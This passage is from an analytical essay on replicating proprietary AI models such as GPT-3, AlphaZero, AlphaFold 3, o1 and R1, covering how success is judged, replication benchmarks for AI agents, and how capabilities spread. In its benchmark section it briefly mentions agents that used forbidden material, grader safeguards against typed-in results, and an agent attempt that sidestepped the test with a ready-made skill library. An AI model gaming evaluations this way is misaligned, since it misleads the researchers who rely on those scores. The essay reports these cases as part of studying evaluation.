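Anyone who plans to fine-tune a replica needs it to match the original model on tasks outside the initial test. Thomas's results show that loss cannot guarantee this, so it is sensible to fine-tune both models on a few different tasks, several times each, and compare the results. Research on misuse needs similar evidence. Gokaslan and colleagues justified releasing their replica partly by arguing that language models help to detect machine-written text. A detector trained on the replica's writing will detect GPT-2's only if the two models write alike, including in their mistakes. Perplexity on human writing does not measure that similarity.

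Some users don't need a replica to match the original's score. Leahy thought that even the failed replica might save somebody computing time as a starting point for a stronger model. Its poor perplexity does not show whether it would, because that depends on its weights.

How a replica works matters when people want to use it on cases the test did not cover or to learn how the original works. For example, RFdiffusion3 can design proteins to fit around other molecules. The study did not test this ability, and a table of existing proteins cannot provide it in general. Checking how a replica works may require reading its code, searching its outputs for copies, and giving it inputs that a shortcut could not handle.

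Research on how a type of network generally works can use replicas that share the original's architecture and were trained on similar text. Several replicas are better than one, because a pattern found in all of them probably comes from their shared architecture and training rather than from chance in a single run. Testing a claim about what a particular unit in GPT-2 does requires GPT-2's own weights, since even an exact replication would arrange its units differently.

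## Is this a distinct category of research?

Someone rebuilding GPT-3 is trying to match an existing model. This differs from testing a claim, where either result is informative, and from improving a method, where the goal is to beat the old version. Whether the difference makes model replication a category of its own matters mostly for practical reasons. Reviewers judge a project by the standards of the category they put it in, and a replica does badly by the usual standards because it isn't new and often isn't better.

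Replicating proprietary language models could be considered a separate category of research for four reasons. Researchers are trying to reproduce a model rather than a claim about the world. They succeed by matching the original, not by improving on it. Their purpose is to let people use and study something that its developer keeps private. They also cannot inspect the original. All four reasons roughly apply to OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, but each fits some other cases poorly.

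### The target is a model

Chinchilla is a counterexample, since researchers have tested its scaling law but are not known to have tried to rebuild the model. Rebuilding a model could therefore seem a rare and expensive way to check claims.

But the work on the scaling law also shows how different the two activities are. The re-analysis exposed a mistake in DeepMind's curve fitting without producing a usable model. A perfect copy of Chinchilla would not have exposed the mistake, because it was not in the model.

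Building a copy does test one claim, that the published method works. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) discuss this in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* in connection with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess and other board games. They argue that independent confirmation is worth more when the developer has not shared the code, because success then leaves no doubt that the method itself works. That seems right, since a team that reuses the original code can also reuse an unreported trick or a bug.

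However, this only works when the copy succeeds. When Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out badly, the natural conclusion was that the copy was flawed, not OpenAI's paper. Unlike a failed test of a scaling law, which can count against the law, a failed copy usually provides little evidence about the original.

### Success means likeness

If the goal is likeness, a replica that scores five points above its original is as far off as one that scores five points below, but few teams would call the higher score a failure. Zhang and colleagues trained the OPT models to "roughly match" GPT-3 while applying newer practices, and they present OPT-175B's carbon footprint, one seventh of GPT-3's, as a significant achievement.

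The carbon footprint does not seriously weaken the claim. It fell because of newer hardware and more efficient training code, which can produce the same model with lower emissions. The newer training data are harder to reconcile with the claim, since a team that cared only about likeness would have used text from the same years as OpenAI's.

A good way to tell what a team is aiming for is to look at what it does when a change would make the model better but less like the original. By this test, OPT-175B is mainly a replication, with some incremental research. Its architecture and most of its hyperparameters follow GPT-3, but its training data do not.

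### The purpose is access

Zhang and colleagues wanted "to bring more voices to the table" in studying the effects of large language models. They openly released the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest model on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

BigScience had a similar purpose when it built BLOOM, but it did not try to copy GPT-3. Companies that wanted better models of their own also built networks of about the same size and ability, so nobody could tell a model's purpose from its architecture and scores alone.

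The best reply is that some research needs a copy of one particular model. Someone who wants to know why GPT-3 answers as it does will learn little from BLOOM. This is a good reason to make copies, but it doesn't make access part of the definition of a copy, because a company could copy a rival's model and keep the copy secret.

### The original cannot be inspected

People also reverse engineer products whose plans are secret. The physicists who built TEA lasers in the 1970s had to work out details that no paper contained. Tanksley and Wunsch describe the copying of AlphaZero as reverse engineering.

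Limited access to the original does not make replicating a language model a different kind of research from reverse engineering. A reverse engineer can normally test the copy against the product, while outsiders have only a paper on Chinchilla. That makes it much harder to know when the replication is finished, but it is a difference in the available evidence, and it varies from model to model. Outsiders could query GPT-3 through an API, and researchers could run LLaMA themselves. If OpenAI published GPT-3's weights, OPT-175B would still be an attempt to copy it.

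Secrecy and access are therefore often factors in model replication, but neither is essential to it. That leaves, as its defining feature, the aim of making a model like a particular other model.

### Two projects and thirteen models

By September 2022, Cottier's survey had found 13 GPT-3-like models, but only one of them, OPT-175B, came from a project that clearly set out to replicate GPT-3. The survey found one other such project, GPT-NeoX-20B, but its model is not among the 13.

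Two projects are too few to support general claims about, for example, how often replication fails. The count is also uncertain because it depends on what each team intended. If EleutherAI had already given up on matching GPT-3 when it settled on 20 billion parameters, only one project would belong in the category.

Even if few projects count as replications, the category can still be useful for recording failures that would otherwise be overlooked. GPT-NeoX-20B was a success as incremental research, but on Cottier's reading it was also a failed attempt to match GPT-3.

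Merging the two would also hide gaps in published descriptions. The RedPajama team was trying to match LLaMA's data, so it discovered how much Meta had left out of its description. A team building its own dataset would have chosen its own web snapshots and never noticed that Meta hadn't specified which ones it used.

GPT-3 may also provide an unusually small sample of replications because so few groups could afford to copy it. Other well-known AI systems have attracted more attempts, so they are a better test of the proposed boundary.

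### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind described the method in a 2017 preprint but did not release the code or the trained network. Volunteers responded by building Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Their home computers played practice games and sent the results to a central server, which trained a new network after every few tens of thousands of games. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, the program beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a computer chess cup in February 2019.

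Lystad, in *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*, describes the Leela team as trying to "replicate and expand on" AlphaZero's success, so the aim was mixed from early on. For most of 2018, the team did not need to choose between replicating and expanding, because it did not know exactly what it was supposed to match.

In December 2018, DeepMind followed its AlphaZero preprint with a full paper that included pseudocode. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists eight differences between Leela and AlphaZero. For example, Leela had followed the preprint in adding random variation to every move of its training games. The text of the final paper described the same method, but the pseudocode applied the variation only to the first 15 moves. Leela also trained on the latest 500,000 games, while AlphaZero used the latest million, and Leela produced new networks four times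 as often.

The team quickly prepared a new version with settings that would make Leela play more like AlphaZero, but it did not make all of them the default. AlphaZero treats a move it has not yet examined as lost, while Leela by default still estimated the move's value from the position before it. The team also set one search constant to 3.0, although it knew AlphaZero used 2.5, because 2.5 made the program search more slowly. The team often chose strength over likeness to AlphaZero, which makes sense for a program that plays in tournaments.

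The distinction between copying and improving is clearer in the board game Go. Facebook's ELF OpenGo was a reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The later program KataGo came from the same line of work but was meant to learn faster. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as OpenGo. DeepMind had not released AlphaGo Zero's network, but OpenGo was public, so KataGo could play against it to help measure the improvement.

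Even the Go projects were not fully independent. Leela Zero, the Go program that Leela Chess Zero grew out of, trained at times on games played by ELF's stronger networks, so its later strength is weaker evidence that outsiders could rebuild AlphaGo Zero from the paper alone.

### Open versions of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in 2024 without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter in protest. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* quotes the biologist Stephanie Wankowicz on the claims made about the program: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them."

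DeepMind's restrictions on commercial use also led to a global race to build a version of AlphaFold 3 that companies could use, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. The MIT team began with AlphaFold 3's approach and then looked for improvements.

OpenFold3, which a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University launched in October 2025, is a closer copy. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* calls it a reconstruction and a facsimile, and reports that the consortium dissected AlphaFold 3's code to build it. AlphaFold 3 was therefore open to at least partial inspection, but companies lacked permission to use it. In November 2026, DeepMind was still the only source of AlphaFold 3's trained parameters, according to *Same Seed, Different Top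 Prediction* (2026).

How well the copies did depends on whether the goal was to resemble the original or to produce good results. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's, with most differences inside the confidence intervals. It also evaluates whether the predicted structures are physically possible. The table includes the open model Chai-1 as well as Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that does much better on these checks.

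| Model | Predictions that pass all physical checks | Distance from AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 58% | |
| Boltz-1 | 43% | 15 points |
| Chai-1 | 27% | 31 points |
| Boltz-1x | 97% | 39 points |

Boltz-1x performs best of the models in the table but matches AlphaFold 3 least closely. A chemist would therefore have good reason to prefer it, though it is a poor choice for studying AlphaFold 3's typical errors.

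Reviews sometimes conflate these two standards. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that open models have "not only reproduced but, in several respects, exceeded" AlphaFold 3's capabilities. That is a reasonable summary for readers choosing a tool, but independent tests found that AlphaFold 3 still led in some areas. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, it generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors bind to their targets. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that it had a slight advantage over models with similar architectures, and suggests training time and data sampling as possible reasons. A model can outperform its original on one measure and trail it on another, and neither result makes it a close copy.

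### Attempts to match o1

OpenAI announced o1, a language model that worked through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users. Many groups soon said they were replicating o1.

In *O1 Replication Journey*, one of the most open projects, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to record their guesses and failures so that others would not have to repeat them. They write that matching o1's performance was not their primary goal, because they had too little information and too few resources. Their main technical idea was to train a model on whole explorations of a problem, including wrong turns and corrections, instead of only the correct solution. With 327 examples, this raised scores on a mathematics test by about eight points compared with ordinary training. The method was their best guess at how o1 worked, but they could not check whether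 the guess was right.

Less than two months later, the same research group took a shortcut in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). They collected worked solutions from o1 through its API and fine-tuned an existing 72-billion-parameter model on them. Their model solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. A one-problem lead means very little on such a short test, but the model clearly came close to o1-preview with little effort.

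Huang and colleagues considered this a warning. They argued that many groups were quietly distilling o1 and presenting the results as technical progress, and that researchers who rely on distillation never learn to build such models themselves. The fine-tuned model also does not meet Cottier's definition, because it started from someone else's weights.

They then scored seven projects, including their own two, on a 100-point Technical Transparency Index, with 14 points for data, 33 for methods, 24 for evaluation and 29 for released materials.

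| Project | Transparency score |
|---|---|
| O1 Journey, second part | 79 |
| O1 Journey, first part | 76 |
| Open O1 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite | 20 |
| k0Math | 16 |
| LLaMA-O1 | 11 |
| Skywork O1 | 0 |

None of the points depend on whether the model resembles o1, so a project could get 100 by describing a completely different system in full detail. The index is useful for deciding whose report to trust, but not for deciding which replica is best. Its makers gave their own work the two highest scores.

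### Open R1

DeepSeek, which developed one of the lower-scoring projects in that list, soon became a target for replication itself. In January 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that performed comparably to o1. The weights and the code for running the model were public, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. The training data were not, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that the model was not truly open source.

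Anyone with enough hardware could use R1 itself, yet Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to rebuild "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline." The first step was to train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done. The second was to rebuild the reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying problems and receiving rewards for good answers. The third was to go from a base model to a finished one in several stages.

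Hugging Face finished the first step in May 2025. The table compares its model with DeepSeek's small model of the same kind. Both started from versions of the same base model, Qwen.

| Test | DeepSeek's model | Open R1's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.3 | 52.7 | +1.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.5 | 89.0 | −4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.4 | 52.8 | +0.4 |
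| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 39.4 | +2.0 |

This is a close match except on MATH-500. Hugging Face lists a second set of scores for DeepSeek's model on these tests, and the two sets differ by up to 1.9 points, so the three small leads could easily be noise.

The project's developers have not marked the other two steps as complete. By April 2026, they had not updated the code for seven months, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. The reinforcement learning was the harder part to rebuild, and the completed step relies on R1's own answers.

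Open R1 is hard to fit into any definition based on secrecy or access to a model. Its goal was to reproduce the recipe, and its small model was mainly a check that part of the recipe worked. This makes it similar to an ordinary scientific replication, but it is also engineering, since its software was meant for others to build on.

Other work on R1 does not separate resembling the model from improving on it. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) surveys attempts to replicate R1 and includes a model that beat R1 on a mathematics test. It also mentions a 7-billion-parameter model that set a new record among open replications of R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model. That record is for the highest score, so it ranks replications by performance rather than by how closely they resemble R1-Zero.

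### Replication as a task for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have also used replication to test and train AI agents. The grading criteria must be precise enough for software to apply, so they are a useful check on what researchers mean by "replication."

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. It barred them from using the original authors' code and disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden material. The papers' authors supplied clarifications where their descriptions were incomplete, which people copying GPT-3 or Chinchilla never had.

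For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors broke the work down into a tree of requirements, with 8,316 individual items in all. An item passes or fails, and each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the items below it. There are three kinds:

- Code development items ask whether the agent wrote code that appears to do what the paper describes.
- Execution items ask whether the code ran.
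- Result match items ask whether the output supports a particular result from the paper.

The grader runs the submission on a fresh machine before marking the last two kinds, so an agent cannot earn those marks by typing in the expected numbers. In 2025, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. Both agents are now several generations old.

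*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a larger set of smaller tasks based on 310 figures from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. The agent gets a paper with one figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to produce that figure from its own experiment. Most of the original experiments were much larger, so the agent has to decide how to shrink them while preserving what they were meant to show.

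An AI judge gives each attempt five marks between 0 and 1 and averages them:

score = (figure + claim + experiment + compute + integrity) / 5

The marks are for how closely the figure matches, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment does what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it followed the rules. A perfect figure alone therefore earns only 0.2. Falck and colleagues state that reproducing the plot is not the same as replicating the result.

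One figure came from Voyager, an agent that learns skills and reuses them on new tasks. The program in Claude's best attempt started with a ready-made library that already included skills for the test tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills carry over. A grader that compared only the figures could have missed this, much as the main score in the ReproBAIT study did not reveal the lookup tables of known proteins.

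Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans experiments and hands most of the coding to GPT-5.5. The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not.

It is less clear how far to trust these scores. The researchers asked experts to rank attempts and used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs of attempts that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

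| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge and expert | 0.19 | about 60% |

The judge is consistent, but it agrees with experts only slightly more often than chance, and the experts do not agree much with one another either. The researchers picked the tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks. Still, if replication were a category with settled standards, experts would probably agree more often on which of two replications is better.

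Neither benchmark gives much support to a separate category for copying models, because both grade the replication of findings. One PaperBench item, for instance, checks whether removing part of a method lowers its scores in every setup, which a replication can show without matching any exact number. Falck and colleagues also see replication as continuous with original research, because both require a researcher to fill in missing details sensibly. To test this, they used another model to generate 20 variations on the original tasks, each with a new dataset or a new claim. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, but nobody had checked the judge against human experts on generated tasks.

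### Three ways to classify the work

If model replication is a distinct category of research, a team should get credit for a close match even if its model is no better than the original, and for a careful attempt that fails. Conferences would need reviewers who judge fidelity instead of novelty. Replication reports would also need a standard form, and software engineering already has one. *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) follows a guideline that covers the original study, the replication, a comparison of their results, and the conclusions drawn from both. The same structure would suit a project like OPT-175B.

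A distinct category would require teams to declare whether their project is a replication, and most of the projects above are only partly replications. Rewarding replicas for their own sake could also be wasteful. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to replicate a model of GPT-3's size would add to the energy these models consume. Once people have one good open copy of a model, another very expensive copy may add little, whereas in most sciences a second independent replication is valuable evidence.

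Others would call this ordinary engineering. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, lists OpenGo and Leela among useful software packages and describes them as reimplementations. On this view, a project earns credit by being used. Open R1 had over 25,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, without finishing two of its three steps. Developers would not need to publish a paper, and the record of their work would be code, release notes and version histories. Such informal records can be very good. Leela's blog post about its eight differences from AlphaZero is more specific than many published replication reports. But engineers have little reason to write up a project that never worked, so failed copies would be the least likely to be recorded.

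The third view, which fits the cases best, is that replication is a purpose a project can have to a greater or lesser degree, alongside others. OPT-175B copied an architecture and updated the data. Leela began as an attempt to replicate AlphaZero and became a stronger chess program. Open R1 tested a recipe while building software. Classifying each project as a whole would hide these differences, so it is better to classify its parts separately.

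On this view, researchers should also get separate credit for each part of their work. The MIT team would get credit for approximating AlphaFold 3 well in Boltz-1 and for improving the physics in Boltz-1x. Existing conferences and journals could publish such work, provided the paper reports similarity to the original separately from improvement and doesn't use a higher score as evidence of a closer copy.

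The weakness is that a team can decide what purpose to claim after seeing its results. It can deny that it was trying to match a model if it fails, or say that it was if its model happens to resemble a famous one. Teams can address this by writing down before training which model they want to match, in what respects, and how close would be close enough. It would also help to publish progress reports during the project, including the setbacks, as Qin and colleagues propose. They argue that this would also make individual contributions to large team projects easier to recognize. Dated reports would also let readers see when a team chose to make its model better rather than closer to the original.

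## How replication spreads capabilities

A developer who keeps a model private controls who can use it, but loses that control when someone publishes a replica. However, other groups can gain the same abilities without copying a model, and few have gained them by replication.

### Routes to a new group

Ben Cottier defined replication for a study presented in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He calls the spread of models, data, code and methods "diffusion" and examined four routes: open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery. The table also lists distillation, leaks and theft.

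| Route | What the new group gets | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The weights | Hardware to run the model | BLOOM |
| Replication | A close copy | A full training run and guesses at missing details | OPT-175B |
| Incremental research | A comparable or better model | A full training run and a change of method | Gopher |
| Independent discovery | A similar model | Everything | No clear case for GPT-3 |
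| Distillation | A model that imitates the original's answers | Access to the original and usually a trained base model | The second *O1 Replication Journey* model |
| Leak | The weights | Hardware to run the model | LLaMA |
| Theft | The weights, and perhaps the code and data | A successful break-in | None known for GPT-3 |

By late 2022, Cottier had found no leak or theft of a model like GPT-3, and two security specialists could not name a real theft of any AI model, though a successful theft might go unnoticed. LLaMA's weights appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

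How much replication has contributed to the spread of capabilities depends on what one counts. Only one of the 13 GPT-3-like models in Cottier's survey, OPT-175B, came from replication. Nine of the others appeared before it, all from incremental research, but none of their developers made the weights widely available.

OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, probably gave more people access to a GPT-3-like model than all the earlier projects combined, but only because Meta also shared the weights. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify to download it, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 3,000. The core teams behind the models in Cottier's database had 73 members in total, counting only the models for which an estimate was possible.

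BLOOM, which was not a replica, became available for anyone to download about two months after OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. Without OPT-175B, researchers would have waited only slightly longer for a model of that size, though not necessarily for one as good as GPT-3.

Once weights are public, using them is much cheaper than training a model. Cottier estimated that it cost $240 to run BLOOM for a day, which was long enough to generate 150 million English words. The same number of words from OpenAI's API cost about $4,000.

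### How long it took to match GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. By December 2020, seven months later, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, which it did not announce for another year. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Another leading developer therefore caught up in about a third of the time it took for outside researchers to get a replication they could study.

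The table gives Cottier's estimates of what the original and the copy required, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
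| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the saving came from hardware. Meta used NVIDIA's A100 processors, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Knowing the published method seems to have saved less. OpenAI's total compute cost was about 4 times that of its final training run, and Meta's was about 3.5 times, so by these rough figures Meta did nearly as much experimenting relative to its final run.

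Cottier was 85% confident that the only groups to have publicly built a GPT-3-like model in those two years were companies that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, and partnerships between such a company and a university, a government body or both. For example, Hugging Face led the partnership that built BLOOM, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million for compute.

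Cottier concluded from the costs that access to compute was the main barrier to replication. On an average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, which came to $1.7 million. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text would have cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of the compute cost. The main ideas were already in published papers.

A small salary bill does not mean that the people were easy to find, however. Few engineers had trained a network this large, and Cottier ranked the shortage of expertise as the next biggest barrier. A simple cost model, which Cottier built to study the trade-off between skill and money, suggests that the two barriers overlap:

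total cost = P × K × D / U

P is the price of renting processors for one training run if they always ran at their theoretical maximum speed. At 2022 prices, this was about $816,000 for GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations on A100s. K is the total compute divided by the compute for the final run, so it grows with every failed attempt. D is the share of the rental price that the group pays, and U is the share of the processors' maximum speed that it achieves.

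| | K | D | U | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Less experienced team renting hardware for a year | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

The less experienced team would pay nearly nine times as much for the same model. Most of the difference comes from K and U, which depend heavily on skill, so inexperience explains some of what looks like a shortage of compute. Cottier judged that only the top three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could probably do it with about $10 million.

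### Checking the forecast for 2024

Cottier also forecast that 20 more developers would build a GPT-3-like model by August 2024, in addition to the 10 or so that had done so by August 2022. The Chinchilla scaling law seemed to cut the cost to a third, and because money is very unevenly distributed, Cottier guessed that this would let ten times as many groups afford such a model. That gave 100 new developers, which Cottier reduced to 20 to allow for the shortage of talent.

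The 6ND rule, which estimates training compute from a model's size and the length of its training, provides a partial check. The developers in the table were all new to this scale, and each published both figures. Cottier's minimum is 10²³ FLOP.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT | 50 billion | 0.57 trillion | 1.7 |
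| MosaicML | MPT-30B | 30 billion | 1.0 trillion | 1.8 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2 | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1.0 trillion | 2.4 |
| Kunlun | Skywork-13B | 13 billion | 3.2 trillion | 2.5 |
| LLM360 | K2-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 |
| 01.AI | Yi-34B | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | 67 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.0 |
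| XVERSE | XVERSE-65B | 65 billion | 2.6 trillion | 10.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 3.0 trillion | 13.0 |

These ten are a minimum, because the list leaves out Mistral AI, which did not say how much text it used, and xAI, whose Grok-1 used only some of its parameters on each token. The full number was probably close to or above 20, so the forecast looks about right or somewhat low.

Cottier's reasoning was weaker than the result. The threefold saving was based on faulty coefficients from DeepMind, and the corrected ones give a saving of about 1.6 times. Cottier also could not have known how much investors would put into language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the ten models was an attempt to copy GPT-3, so replication's share of new developers shrank further.

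### Why the cost keeps falling

GPT-2 has the longest record of replication attempts. The table covers its largest version, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and includes only the compute for one successful run.

| Date | Project | Cost | Test of parity with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | About $43,000 | |
| 2019 | Brown University's OpenGPT-2 | About $50,000 | Similar perplexity on most test sets |
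| July 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c | $672 | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat | $73 | CORE score, one run |
| March 9, 2026 | nanochat | About $43 | CORE score, average of five runs |
| March 14, 2026 | nanochat | About $40 | CORE score |

The figure for OpenAI is an estimate from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which assumes 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The two March figures are training times of 1.80 and 1.65 hours multiplied by nanochat's hardware price of $24 an hour. The shorter time comes from RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's code.

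Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, calculates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The fall from GPT-3 to OPT-175B was similar, at about 2.7 per year, but it covers only two years and mostly reflects one new generation of processors.

The test for matching GPT-2 changed between runs, so the table does not show how the price of one fixed product changed. The 2024 run matched GPT-2's HellaSwag accuracy, but Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) notes that the run's evaluations were not comprehensive. Model size can also cause confusion. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports on a copy of the smallest GPT-2. A few days later, Willison wrote that anyone could train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20, although the largest version still cost over thirty times as much to train.

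Noise matters too, because developers shorten training until the model barely passes. On March 3, Karpathy trained the same model seven times. The CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. The average passed by only 0.0006, about a third of its standard error. The five runs of March 9 averaged 0.2690, a much safer margin, so $43 is the lowest cost with good evidence of matching GPT-2's CORE score.

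### Hardware, methods and shared software

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* divides the 74-fold fall in training cost between 2019 and 2024, from $50,000 to $672, into three factors. Hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation. Karpathy's run needed about a third as many operations, because it used under 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, while OpenAI probably used about 100 billion. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for software that uses the hardware more fully.

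The division between hardware and software is very uncertain. The hardware figure is based on a peak speed for NVIDIA's H100 that ordinary 16-bit training cannot reach. The realistic peak is about half as high, which would cut the hardware factor to 5.5 and double the software factor to 4.5. The number of operations is equally doubtful. The figure of 100 billion tokens is based on OpenAI going through its text ten times, but Thomas used an estimate of about 42 times. With 42 passes and the lower peak speed, cheaper hardware and fewer operations would explain the whole fall and leave nothing for software.

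Evidence since 2024 is better, because contributors to public speed contests log every change. In the NanoGPT speedrun, they compete to train a model the size of GPT-2 small to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. The post finds that training became about 30 times faster, almost entirely because it used fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1, perhaps because the starting code was already well optimized. Some of the tricks work only for small models, so the contest probably overstates the savings for large ones.

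nanochat's record shows the kinds of change involved. nanochat got from 3.04 hours to 2.91 by doing most of its arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which made each update slightly worse but much faster. Larger batches brought the time down to 2.76 hours. A new collection of text, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, then helped cut it to 2.02 hours, after Karpathy had tried several other collections without success.

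The next improvement, to 1.80 hours, came from AI agents that experimented on a smaller model without human direction. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI agents are also credited with four recent records in the NanoGPT contest. In the ReproBAIT study, agents rebuilt some biology tools for under $20 per attempt. Agents may therefore start to replace some of the scarce expertise that made GPT-3 hard to copy, at least for small models whose results they can check quickly.

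Shared software saves newcomers work even when it doesn't lower their compute costs. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3 across many processors. NVIDIA published a substitute, Megatron-LM, and a 2021 paper on using it for very large models. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on it. One of the Brown students who replicated GPT-2 said that with Megatron and enough money, a high school student could have done the same.

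Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. As other groups publish data, tools and smaller models, building something like a private model gradually gets easier, until it no longer takes unusual knowledge. A developer can slow the process by keeping its own tools private but cannot stop others from publishing theirs.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Researchers now usually measure diffusion by how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the scores of proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model, finds the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests, and counts the days between them.

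| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days | 177 days |

The last column includes only the leading Chinese and American open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open model. The calculation also excludes private models, so the lag behind the best model in any laboratory could be longer.

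Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. At equal dates, the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At that pace, they would reach the closed models' present level in 3.1 months.

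Some abilities spread more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mozilla finds a large gap in professional office work, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. But Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of operating a computer through text commands, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8.

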